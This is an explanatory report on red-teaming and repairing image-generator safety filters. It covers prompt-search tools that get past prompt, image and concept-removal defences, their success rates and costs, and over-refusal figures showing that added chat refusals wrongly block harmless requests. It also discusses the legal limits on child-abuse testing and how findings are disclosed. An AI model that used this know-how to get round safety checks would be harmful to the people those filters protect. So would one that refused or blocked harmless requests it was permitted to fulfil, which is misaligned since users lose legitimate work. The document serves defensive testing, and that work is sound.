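A policy change can also mean that a confirmed failure no longer counts as one. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes such a change for the image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025. OpenAI had tried to prevent its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but the new policy allowed adult public figures and permitted hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by an OpenAI employee, attributes the more permissive rules partly to more precise technical controls. After a change like this, somebody has to relabel the regression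 set. Otherwise it will count permitted pictures as failures, and engineers will block legitimate requests to fix them.

### Choosing the layer to repair

A prompt filter takes little compute because it stops a request before the model generates an image, but a search can usually find other wordings that produce the same image. A check on the finished image works regardless of the wording. Retraining the model can stop it from generating the image at all, but this takes longer and may make its other images worse.

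The best choice can differ between modes of the same product. In its April 2026 test of Images 2.0, OpenAI found that the prompt filter caught 77 per cent of violations in standard mode but only 48 per cent in thinking mode. The image filter's rate fell less, from 87 to 77 per cent. Of the 464 violations in thinking mode, both filters caught 173, the image filter alone caught 184, the prompt filter alone caught 49, and neither caught 58.

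The 58 failures that would have reached a user need repair first. Another 233, half of the total, were stopped by a single filter, compared with 28 per cent in standard mode. If a later update weakened that filter, some of them would reach users, so engineers should also look at failures that only one layer stopped.

Better instructions can sometimes improve a filter without retraining. In *FVH-Bench*'s comparison of detectors, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 out of 100 with a general safety policy and 90.8 with instructions that split the harm into separate conditions. The much smaller Qwen3-VL improved from 49.8 to 80.4. LlavaGuard, a specialised safety model, scored 1.6. The same people wrote the new instructions and built the benchmark, so an owner would have to repeat the comparison on its own failures.

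A system can also edit a possibly unsafe picture instead of withholding it. *SafeEditor* (2025) reports that this approach rejects fewer harmless images than filters on prompts or outputs do. The user still gets a picture, though not exactly the one requested.

### What a repair does to harmless requests

The easiest way to reduce prohibited pictures is to refuse more requests, so every re-test needs harmless prompts as well. In March 2025, OpenAI measured both unsafe output and over-refusal with an automated test built from red teamers' conversations. It ran the test with only its prompt and image filters, and again with the chat model also able to refuse. It then repeated the comparison on machine-written conversations and on prompts meant to reflect real use.

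| Test material | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5. If both rates are shares of the same conversations, that is about five wrongful refusals for every unsafe result prevented. On the real-world prompts the ratio was about one to one, so a team that looked only at adversarial tests would have overestimated the burden of wrongful refusals on ordinary users. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include these rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the newer protections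 block acceptable requests.

Sometimes a company accepts over-refusal on purpose. OpenAI did not allow edits to photographs of children when it released its 2025 generator, and it tuned its age classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On nearly 4,000 test images, the classifier recognised 97 per cent of the real-looking children. The published figures imply that it mislabelled about one in five real-looking adults as children. Many owners would accept that error rate for this rule, but few would accept it for a rule on cartoon violence.

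For *OVERT*, the largest test of over-refusal, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts containing alarming words. One asked for a tutorial about fireworks in the game Minecraft. They also produced harmful counterparts for part of the set and compared how five systems treated the two kinds of prompt.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
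|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The systems are also old, but comparing them is still useful. Safer systems tended to over-refuse more, with a rank correlation of 0.898, which Cheng and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off. But DALL·E 3's developer interface was both safer and less restrictive than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, so a better filter can improve safety and reduce over-refusal.

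Some filters were plainly reacting to words. In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts and 67 per cent of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 and 58.4 per cent. Rewriting harmless prompts to avoid refusals cut Imagen 3's refusals in that category from 48 to 2 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

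### Two hundred confirmed prompts

Suppose a search sends 1,333 prompts three times each, about 4,000 requests, and reviewers confirm 200 of the prompts, or 15 per cent. Engineers sort the 200 into 20 causes with ten prompts each. They pick four causes at random and set aside all 40 of their prompts as a held-out set, which nobody working on the repair may see. They use 120 of the remaining 160 prompts to train a new filter and put the other 40 in the regression set.

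The table shows invented results for three possible filters. To keep it simple, every prompt worked every time on the old system.

| Test | Filter that blocks the exact wordings | Filter that learned the 16 known causes | Filter that learned the rule more broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 training prompts | 0 succeed | 0 succeed | 0 succeed |
| 40 regression prompts | 40 succeed | 2 succeed | 2 succeed |
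| 40 held-out prompts | 40 succeed | 36 succeed | 6 succeed |
| Fresh search, same budget | 15% succeed | 9% succeed | 3% succeed |

All three filters score perfectly on the training prompts, even though the one that blocks exact wordings has hardly made the system safer. The regression set reveals that filter's failure but can't distinguish between the other two, because its prompts have the same causes as the training prompts. A held-out set drawn at random from all 200 prompts would have had the same limitation.

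Google describes a similar separation in its technical report on Imagen 3 (2024), where a group outside the development team runs "assurance evaluations" on prompts withheld from the developers.

Even a perfect score on the held-out set would leave a lot of doubt, because its 40 prompts come from only four causes. If the prompts for each cause succeed or fail together, the upper limit on the failure rate is

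1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53 per cent.

The held-out set also becomes a less reliable test once engineers have used its results to adjust the filter, because they have in effect trained on it. The team can then move those prompts to the regression set and hold out new ones from the next search.

In reality, many prompts work only some of the time. If each image from a prompt has a 20 per cent chance of being prohibited, three new images will all be harmless with a probability of

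0.8³ = 51 per cent.

Re-running 120 such prompts on an unchanged system would therefore make about 61 of them look fixed. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the old and new versions side by side and generating the same number of images with each.

The same comparison works for harmless requests. Suppose that testers send 1,000 of them to both versions, and the new one refuses 12 that the old one accepted and accepts two that the old one refused. The McNemar test gives

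*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013,

so the repair has probably increased over-refusal, by about one percentage point. If the prompts resemble normal use, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 10,000 more of them. Whoever approves the release has to decide whether the failures it prevents are serious enough to justify that.

### Repairs under a new search

Adversarial training builds the search into the repair. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies it to concept removal in a method called AdvUnlearn. The software first searches for a prompt *c*\* that brings the removed content back. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following sum small, and repeats both steps:

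removal error(θ, *c*\*) + γ × quality error(θ).

The quality term uses a separate collection of ordinary prompts, and γ sets its weight. The researchers added it because adversarial training alone caused a significant loss of image quality. They also found that training the text encoder gave better protection and preserved quality better than training the part of the model that predicts the noise. The trained encoder can also protect other diffusion models.

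The repair held up less well against AutoPrompt, a search tool from the following year. On AdvUnlearn's nudity test, AutoPrompt succeeded about three times as often as the older Prompting4Debugging, so re-testing only with the older tool would have missed about two-thirds of the measured failure rate.

Li and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompts that different tools had found, producing one repaired model per tool, and tested every model on every tool's prompts. The model trained on DREAM's prompts had the lowest failure rate on all the prompt sets, including those from tools it had not been trained on. Models trained on the other tools' prompts mostly failed to resist prompts from tools outside their training. This is good evidence that variety in the training prompts matters. However, the test prompts were found before the repair, so a new search against the repaired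 models could have found more failures. The comparison also has no figures for image quality or over-refusal, so the best model might just have been the most restrictive.

Another of their experiments did change the defence, using an image classifier as an output filter at two thresholds. One wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless images and the other 5 per cent. At the stricter threshold, DREAM's success rate fell from 43.3 to 16.7 per cent by human count, and FLIRT's from 6.7 per cent to zero. Testing with FLIRT alone would have made the stricter filter look perfect. The percentages fit samples of 30 prompts, so they are rough. Zero successes in 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent.

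### When the success rate falls

A lower success rate after a repair may mean that the system has improved or that the search tool no longer suits it. Results from Li and colleagues help tell these explanations apart. They trained DREAM's prompt writer against CA, a concept removal method, and 76 per cent of its prompts succeeded. They then used it on four other protected systems, first without further training and again after 50 extra training steps. The last column gives the results of prompt writers trained from scratch on each system.

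| New target | Reused writer | After 50 more steps | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 57.4% | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| UCE | 77.4% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| RECE | 75.5% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 40.7% | 48.3% | 64.7% |

Suppose an owner replaced CA with the image filter and kept testing with the old writer. The success rate would drop by 35 points, from 76 to 40.7 per cent, but with a writer trained on the new system it would drop by only 11 points. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement would come from using the old writer. The result for RECE is more worrying, because switching from CA to RECE seems to change nothing when tested with the old writer, but tests with a newly trained writer show that RECE is considerably weaker.

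The best check is to run the same search on the old version in the same week. If it still finds failures at the old rate, the search is working, though it may not suit the new version. If the rate has fallen there too, something in the search has changed. The prompt-writing model may have started refusing, for instance, or someone may have changed the judge. Owners should therefore keep a runnable copy of the previous release.

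After a change, the team should also retrain the writer or start from fresh instructions. An owner who knows how the filters work can speed up retraining. When Li and colleagues removed a keyword filter's blocked words from the writer's vocabulary, training took about 150 steps instead of 280 and ended at a similar success rate.

### Cost, frequency and stopping

List prices depend on the model and on the size and quality of the picture. At an assumed 5 cents an image, 4,000 requests cost

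4,000 × $0.05 = $200.

An automated judge at 1 cent an image adds $40. If it flags 400 images, and three people each spend 30 seconds on every flagged image and on 200 that it passed, the review takes 15 hours of work. At $40 an hour, that is $600, most of the $840 total. Running the search weekly for one rule would cost about $44,000 a year, excluding repairs. Reviewers also need limits on their exposure to such pictures, which raises the cost further.

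To choose a frequency, suppose that a weakness can appear at any time, that searches run every *T* days, and that each has a chance *d* of finding it. The average delay before discovery is

*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2).

With one search of 4,000 requests every 28 days and a 90 per cent chance of success, the delay is about 17 days. If the team splits the budget into four weekly searches of 1,000 requests, each has a 44 per cent chance of success and the delay falls to about 12.5 days, assuming that success depends only on the total number of requests. The gain may disappear in practice, because an adaptive search needs many requests before earlier results help it choose better prompts. A mixed schedule avoids some of this problem. The team runs the regression set after every change, a full search before each major release and at least once a month, and an immediate search after a serious incident.

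A search should stop when it no longer finds new causes, even if it still finds new prompts. If the team has used the last 1,000 requests to test 333 prompts and found no new cause, then by the rule of three the chance of finding one is at most about 0.9 per cent per prompt for that tool and those starting points. That may be enough for a mild violation. For a severe one, the team should try a different tool or ask people to write new starting prompts before it stops. If the team finds a serious failure early, it has reason to start repairing it at once, while the search continues.

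### After release

Monitoring covers cases the tests left out. A sudden rise in blocked requests under one rule may mean that a prompt is spreading, while a rise in complaints about refusals may mean that a fix was too broad. Neither signal shows what the filters missed, so the owner also needs user reports and, where privacy rules allow, reviews of a random sample of delivered pictures.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had retrained its safety reasoning model in response to feedback, expanded its monitoring and added separate evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. Outsiders can't verify these statements from the card, which doesn't report how many failures the company found, how long repairs took or how many past failures came back. Google's account of withheld prompts has the same limitation. PyRIT's code is public, so anyone can inspect the tool, but not how Microsoft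 used it on a particular product. NIST's profile is voluntary, and a company's claim to follow it doesn't show that its repairs work.

Outsiders can check how the public product behaves. Cheng and colleagues measured refusals this way, and Mindgard changed a few words in a prompt to show that a repair was too narrow. A company could make its claims easier to check, without revealing any prompts, by publishing the number of confirmed causes and repairs, the failure rates on held-out prompts, the results of equal searches before and after repair, and the change in over-refusal.

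## Staff, legal limits and disclosure

A continuous programme needs tool engineers to maintain the search and its logs, policy specialists to turn each rule into criteria that a judge can apply, people to review the images, and a manager with authority to delay a release, who should not be the person who promised the launch date.

The testers should also report to someone outside the product team, because they make many choices that affect the result. In White Circle's comparison of thresholds, raising the judge's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would have cut the number of flagged images by about two-thirds. A team under pressure to launch could raise the threshold and report a large improvement without changing the generator.

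Separating the testers from the product engineers can slow the search, because testers search faster when they know how the filters work. A company can avoid most of this delay by giving the testers full access to the system's logs while keeping the held-out prompts from the product engineers. Even then, both teams work for a company that wants to release its product, so internal separation is a weaker safeguard than testing by outsiders.

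### People who review the pictures

IBTimes UK reports that some of the pictures from the altered ChatGPT prompt left Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the prompt, "shaken, and in tears". Reviewers in a weekly programme see such pictures regularly. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Prompt search adds to the strain because the share of disturbing pictures rises as the search improves.

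Limits on reviewers' exposure affect how many searches a company can run. In the earlier example of a 4,000-request search, three people each looked at 600 pictures, which took a total of 15 hours for one rule. Ten rules a week would take 150 hours, so a company that limited each reviewer to ten hours a week would need 15 reviewers.

The company could instead have one person look at every picture and send only the doubtful ones to two others. If 30 per cent were doubtful, the review would take eight hours instead of 15. The company should still get three labels for each picture in a random sample, because otherwise it can't measure how well its reviewers agree.

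Greyscale and blurring have the best experimental evidence of the common protections. Google researchers tried both on working moderators in 2019. Greyscale eased the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred pictures hard to work with. A year later, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin let online workers uncover parts of a blurred picture as needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. Both experiments were short, so they can't show whether either measure prevents lasting harm. Greyscale may suit nudity better than gore, because a reviewer may need colour to recognise blood.

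Rotation to other work, daily limits and counselling are sensible precautions, but they have much less experimental support. OpenAI's guide for developers includes advice on protecting reviewers, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

### Sexual images of children

For most content rules, a tester can generate a prohibited image, confirm the failure and keep the image as evidence. With sexual images of minors, each of these steps may be a crime, and blurring the images would not make them legal. A successful search would create illegal images, send them to a judge model that may run on another company's servers, save them in a log and show them to reviewers.

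A search for something else could accidentally produce a sexual image of a child. For example, a search for adult nudity might drift towards young-looking figures. The tool should therefore run an age classifier before it stores or displays any image, and stop if the age is in doubt. The team should also agree in advance with its lawyers on how to handle such an image, because even emailing it to a colleague for advice could be an offence.

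US federal law on child sexual abuse material has long covered computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and it has no general exemption for safety testing. State laws vary. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for state legislatures to clarify that their laws cover AI-generated material, and encourages "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers". Broadening the legal definition without protecting testing would put testers at greater legal risk.

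Some companies describe their testing only in general terms. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible". Outsiders can't tell from this how much it tests.

### The British plan to authorise testers

The United Kingdom has chosen to give selected testers a legal defence. In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, and that the government would authorise testers only under rigorous conditions (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

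The bill originally allowed ministers to authorise tests only for child sexual abuse material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes a replacement that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

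The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWF.

| Provision | Effect on testers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law on abuse images | Making, possessing or distributing them is a crime, including images made with AI | In force |
| New offence on image generators | Up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying a tool for creating such images | Not in force in late August 2026 |
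| Testing defence | Ministers can protect authorised testers from prosecution | Needs regulations that say who may test, and how |

The Act therefore does not authorise anyone by itself. Before creating any images, an organisation needs to confirm that regulations are in force and that they cover both the organisation and the planned test.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalise making or adapting a "thing", including a computer program, for creating these images or "facilitating" their creation. That could cover a prompt-search tool aimed at such images, or a model that researchers retrained to see whether removed content would return. A company's directors and managers can also be guilty if they consent to the offence, so whoever approves the tests has a personal reason to get legal advice.

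The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models to produce abuse images. However, a court would apply the wording of the Act, not the factsheet. The Act contains a defence for work to prevent or investigate crime, which the accused has to prove, but it applies only to the offence of having the tool and does not cover making the images.

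The Act also extends an existing ban on manuals for abusers to cover guidance on creating abuse images, which might include written records such as a log of successful prompts. This provision was not in force in late August either.

The scheme allows companies to test but does not require them to. Some campaigners want the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

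### Tests that create no illegal image

Without authorisation, a company can still test parts of its system separately, after taking legal advice.

- **Prompt filter.** The team sends written requests to the filter while the image generator is disconnected, so the system can't draw anything.
- **Age classifier.** The team uses lawful photographs of children and adults, as OpenAI did for its 2025 generator.
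- **Image model.** The team checks whether the model can draw explicit pictures of adults. Runway keeps sexual content involving adults as well as minors out of its training data. A model that can't draw adult nudity is less likely to produce sexual images of children.
- **Training data.** Software compares the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, a technique called hash matching.
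- **Output check.** An organisation with lawful access to abuse images runs the check on images that already exist.

These tests can reveal a weak component, but their results can't be combined into a reliable overall failure rate. Suppose the prompt filter stops 99 per cent of written requests and the output check catches 90 per cent of existing abuse images. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.1 per cent, but that figure is accurate only if the two layers' misses are independent and the existing images resemble what the generator would draw.

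The tests are weakest on innocent-looking prompts that produce prohibited images. A prompt filter should let an innocent prompt through, and the only way to find out what the generator would do with it is to generate the image. In other categories, these are the failures that prompt search finds best.

### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

An output check for abuse images is hard to evaluate because the test data is illegal to possess. Fewer than five commercial classifiers are designed to detect previously unknown abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and their makers have published little about how well they work.

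OpenAI (2026) broke with this practice on 16 November, when it published a model card for a new classifier. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system, gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and evaluation. The evaluation could therefore use existing abuse images instead of newly generated ones.

On images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same result expressed differently, since

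1 / (1 − 0.48) = 1.92.

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520, of which about 200 would still show abuse. Reviewers would see fewer harmless images but about as many abusive ones, closer together. The classifier therefore reduces reviewers' workload more than their exposure to traumatic material.

The results from OpenAI's partners measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations, a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that share also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

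The most important disclosure is that detection rates differ by race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups. It therefore missed 38.7 per cent of the images tagged as showing Black children and 9.7 to 15.5 per cent of the others. If the same rates held for a generator's output, an abuse image would be two and a half to four times as likely to get past the check if it appeared to show a Black child.

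Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with revealing the gap and call on it to investigate the causes. They say other developers publish no such figures, so nobody knows whether those developers' classifiers are better. They also note that image classifiers respond to physical appearance, which US racial categories do not measure.

The card evaluates a classifier, so it does not show how often any image generator produces abuse images. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST's free tool, Coop, provides both functions, which makes the classifier practical for small companies.

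### The European ban

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child-abuse images applies from 2 December 2026. According to AI Forensics, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider of a general image generator can violate the ban without intending this use.

The word "reasonable" suggests that one failure does not automatically violate the ban, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much protection is enough. A provider that had never installed a check would be in a poor position, and most of the small applications that AI Forensics examined had none. A provider would be in a much better position if it could show what it had tested, what had failed and how it had fixed the failures.

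For intimate images of adults, that evidence can come from ordinary red teaming. Testers can upload AI-generated portraits, or photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, and start with plain requests to undress the person. For child-abuse images, the evidence will mostly have to come from indirect tests, because a duty to have safeguards does not permit anyone to test those safeguards by creating illegal images.

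### Rules and risks for outside testers

OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safety systems, and red teaming by outside researchers consists largely of such attempts. A researcher who finds a serious failure may therefore lose the account needed to check whether OpenAI has fixed it.

The rules on child-abuse material are stricter. OpenAI bans people who try to generate it and reports them to NCMEC, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. In November 2026 the company added warnings to ChatGPT. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, when ChatGPT flags an attempt, it removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to account closure and a report to the authorities. These measures against abusers are reasonable, and no outsider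 should test this category on a hosted service without explicit legal authorisation.

Account restrictions can also distort measurements in other categories. If a service becomes stricter with an account after repeated violations, a falling success rate may reflect the account's history instead of a better filter. Testers can check for this by sending some of the same prompts from an account with no violations, if the provider allows it.

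A common proposal is a "safe harbour", in which a company publicly promises not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, follow published rules and report what they find. It would remove much of the risk for research on violence, hate or adult nudity. But a company can't promise immunity from prosecution, so a safe harbour would have to exclude sexual images of children. If the company chose who qualified, it could leave out its critics, which is a good reason to let an independent body decide.

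Denis Shilov, the founder of White Circle, would go further and make independent testing compulsory. He told Ars Technica, as reported by Infobae, that the laboratories evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. Voluntary testing also does little about companies that would prefer not to know what it would find. Governments already have some capacity for this work. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with developers before release, and last year it reported that it could override the safeguards of every system it tested.

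The main difficulty is deciding what to require. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, who led the RISE study, told reporters that the field lacks agreed minimum standards for measuring these weaknesses. Without them, a company could satisfy a legal duty with an easy prompt list or a scoring method that misses most violations. A compulsory pass mark would also reward companies for preparing for one test. Testing firms paid by the companies they test would have a reason to be lenient.

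Requiring services to admit independent testers and publish comparable results would avoid some of these problems, because the testers could choose their own prompts. The rule would be worth having, at least for large services, even before anyone agrees on a pass mark. Small companies might need a cheaper version, such as testing with plain requests and checking that the promised filters are switched on.

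### What to publish

An outside tester has to get the finding to someone who can fix it before publishing. Mindgard says its first report to OpenAI received only an automated reply. A company can avoid this by naming a person responsible for such reports, confirming that it has reproduced the failure and giving a date for the repair. The tester can set a deadline for publication, as is usual in computer security, and extend it if the company is making progress on the repair.

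Testers also have to decide when to stop. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that more troubling images might have appeared if his researchers had continued. Once testers have shown that a failure exists and how far it extends, further images add little to the report and can harm the people who look at them.

White Circle chose to publish its method but not its finds. Kharlapenko and colleagues planned to release the following when the paper was published.

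| To be released | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The software needed to reproduce the search | The approaches that the search discovered |
| The local test system built on FLUX.2 | The final prompts |
| Judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury | Judging criteria for hate and suicide |
| | The unsafe images |

The preprint says the researchers coordinate with affected companies before publication. According to Infobae, White Circle shared its results with some laboratories through mutual contacts. Infobae still described the code release as a plan, so the company's promise does not yet show that outsiders can reproduce the work.

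Even with the code, other researchers could check only some of the results. They could run new searches for nudity and compare the failure rates, but they could not reproduce the high estimate for hate on GPT-Image-2 because the judging criteria for that category would remain secret. This is unfortunate because human annotators also agreed least about hate.

Withholding the prompts gives limited protection if anyone can run the search software to find more. The language model that writes the prompts is free to download, and at an assumed 5 cents an image, each confirmed success would cost about $2 on Nano Banana 2 and $7 on GPT-Image-2. An attacker would still need some technical skill and would have to avoid being banned after thousands of suspicious requests, but most of the misuse risk comes from releasing the software.

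There are still good reasons to release the search method. Companies could run it on their own products, and other researchers could find mistakes in it, as White Circle did with earlier tools. A published prompt is useful to defenders for less time, because a company may block its exact wording within days, and anyone can copy it before then.

White Circle could make its results easier to check by giving the prompts, images and labels to a small group of independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers could relabel a random sample, count the distinct causes and publish the totals. The affected companies would receive the prompts for their own products. The reviewers could also see the secret criteria for hate and suicide under the same agreement, so that someone outside White Circle would at least have checked the figures based on them.
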